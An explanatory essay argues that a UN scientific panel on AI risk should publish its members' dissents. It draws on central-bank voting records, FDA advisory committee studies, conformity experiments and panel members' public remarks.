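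The US Federal Reserve publishes named votes on its decisions and anonymous forecasts. Four times a year, up to 19 officials each mark the interest rate they think appropriate at the end of each of the next few years, and the Fed publishes the marks in a chart known as the dot plot. Readers see the full spread without being told who holds which view, but outliers can be easy to identify. In September 2025 one dot for the end of that year was far below the rest. Commentators guessed that it belonged to Stephen Miran, who had joined the Fed's board that week, and he confirmed it. A UN Panel member whose public estimate of catastrophe was well known would be similarly easy to identify.

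### What a dissent tells the reader

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a scientific panel need not lose authority when its members disagree in public. In their view, a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation, and a minority that the others can't simply dismiss improves it. Demanding unanimity makes deliberation worse, because it gives members a reason to hide their doubts or avoid hard questions.

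Beatty and Moore recommend what they call deliberative acceptance. All members, even those who don't believe a conclusion, agree to let it stand as the group's position, and the group reports how far its members agree. A dissenter who accepts the conclusion on these terms and says, for example, "I still think this is wrong, but the others considered my evidence properly" gives readers better evidence that the debate was fair than the chair's assurance does.

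The UN Panel could report much about how it deliberated. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a General Assembly meeting on 19 June, Bengio describes seven working groups whose members could all read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Volunteers from each group also met weekly to settle urgent editorial questions, and anyone on the Panel could join them. This account lacks testimony from a member who lost an argument.

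Votes can also contain information that the joint decision leaves out. In 2004 the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that the gap between the average rate the Bank of England's rate-setting committee members voted for and the rate they set helped to predict the next change. In the final vote of August 2025 the average was about 4.11%, slightly above the 4% the committee chose, which suggested some reluctance to cut further. The Bank left the rate at 4% at its next two meetings. If a UN Panel vote on a risk moved from 35–5 to 24–16 in a year, a government would know that opinion was shifting before the Panel's wording changed.

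A single dissent is much harder to interpret. Suppose each of 40 members has a 2% chance of dissenting for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a grudge or an employer's interests. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

The chance of five or more such dissents is about 0.1%. Readers should expect about one objection even when the evidence is clear, but five would be hard to dismiss unless the dissenters had coordinated or shared an interest. Panels should publish the number of dissents, and readers should judge a lone dissent mainly by the reasons given for it.

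### Money, headlines and social pressure

The strongest argument against printing dissents is that someone may have paid for them. Tobacco companies funded scientists for decades to keep the link between smoking and disease looking unsettled. A company can't add a dissenter to a panel once the members are chosen, but it may already employ a member or fund a member's laboratory. The Panel's links to donors who had financed AI companies make this concern more than theoretical.

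Attaching names to views makes a company's influence on experts easier to find. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study of nearly 1,400 people who had voted on advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted in favor of a drug's maker about 52% of the time, while members with ties only to that company did so about 63% of the time. She could make this comparison because the members' votes and financial interests were on record. A company's influence on an unsigned consensus text would leave no comparable record, although the company might gain more by softening a sentence that all 40 members of a panel endorse than by paying for one dissent.

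The press and the public may also give a dissent too much weight. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2014 that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy in a survey experiment. This effect resembles that of false balance, and a panel can limit it in the same way, by stating how many members dissented. In Michael Salamone's experiments with US Supreme Court rulings, however, people who disliked a ruling on the most contentious subjects were more willing to accept it when some judges had dissented, perhaps because they could see that their side had been heard. AI risk may become as contentious, but readers of a technical assessment mostly want to know what is true, and a dissent gives them a reason to be less sure of the assessment's conclusions.

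Publicity should reveal disagreement, but it can also discourage people from voicing it. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that officials then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals during discussion. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced officials prepared more thoroughly after the change but challenged their colleagues less. These studies concern transcripts of debate, which are more intrusive than a signed statement at the end, but they still suggest that a panel should keep its discussions private and publish only the final positions.

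The first person to dissent takes the greatest risk. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing actors unanimously give a wrong answer. When one actor gave the right answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of what they had been. Assessing AI risk is a different task, but the result is a reason for a panel to collect objections from all members privately and at the same time. Members would then find out whether colleagues share their doubts before deciding whether to sign.

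### What members say outside the text

The report has no place for disagreement, so members express their own views elsewhere. In her June speech to the General Assembly, Maria Ressa said that "consensus has a cost", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She recalled moments of "hair-tearing frustration" and said that putting brilliant people together "makes disagreement more precise". The Panel has a mandate to document such disagreements. She also said that reaching consensus across national lines had been remarkably easy. The hard arguments were presumably about something else, but she didn't say what.

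One member's stronger views appear in the Panel's references. The executive summary warns that the concentration of AI "could enable authoritarian capture". The reference list includes a 2026 paper by Mark Coeckelbergh, the member from Belgium, titled *Technofascism: AI, Big Tech, and the New Authoritarianism*. The title is much blunter than the summary, and an official who noticed it could reasonably wonder how many of the other 39 members would accept it.

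Contributors to the Safety Report also disagree in public. The 2026 edition lists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor as a member of the writing group. Hinton has estimated the risk of extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. Paul Christiano, who has since estimated the risk of loss of control, was a senior adviser to the interim edition before he joined the US government's AI safety institute. None of them contradicts the Safety Report, which contains no such estimates, but a minister who wants to know how far its contributors differ has to collect their interviews and essays.

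The Straits Times reported that three Panel members spoke at an event in New York on 21 September 2026, the day the Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Joelle Barral rejected appeals to fear and wanted scientists to work out what they know and what they don't. Ressa thought the polarised debate was turning into "ideology". Bengio called for a rational worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and "the severity of the risks".

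All three wanted calmer language, and the newspaper's headline was about experts warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, which fits Barral's remarks best. Bengio had asked for more discussion of how severe the risks are, and he thinks the conditions for a loss of control came together that summer, so the headline alone could mislead readers into concluding that all three thought people were exaggerating the danger. As reported, none of them disputed a sentence in the Panel's text, so their remarks were differences of emphasis, not dissents from particular findings.

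The Panel could publish its members' disagreements. Since November 2025, the minutes of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have included a short signed paragraph from each member, whether or not they voted with the majority. Because everyone writes one, much of the stigma of dissent disappears. If each of the Panel's 40 members wrote 100 words, its annual report would be 4,000 words longer. To make the paragraphs comparable, the Panel could ask each member to name the finding they doubt most, the evidence that would change their mind, and any employer or funder with an interest in that finding.
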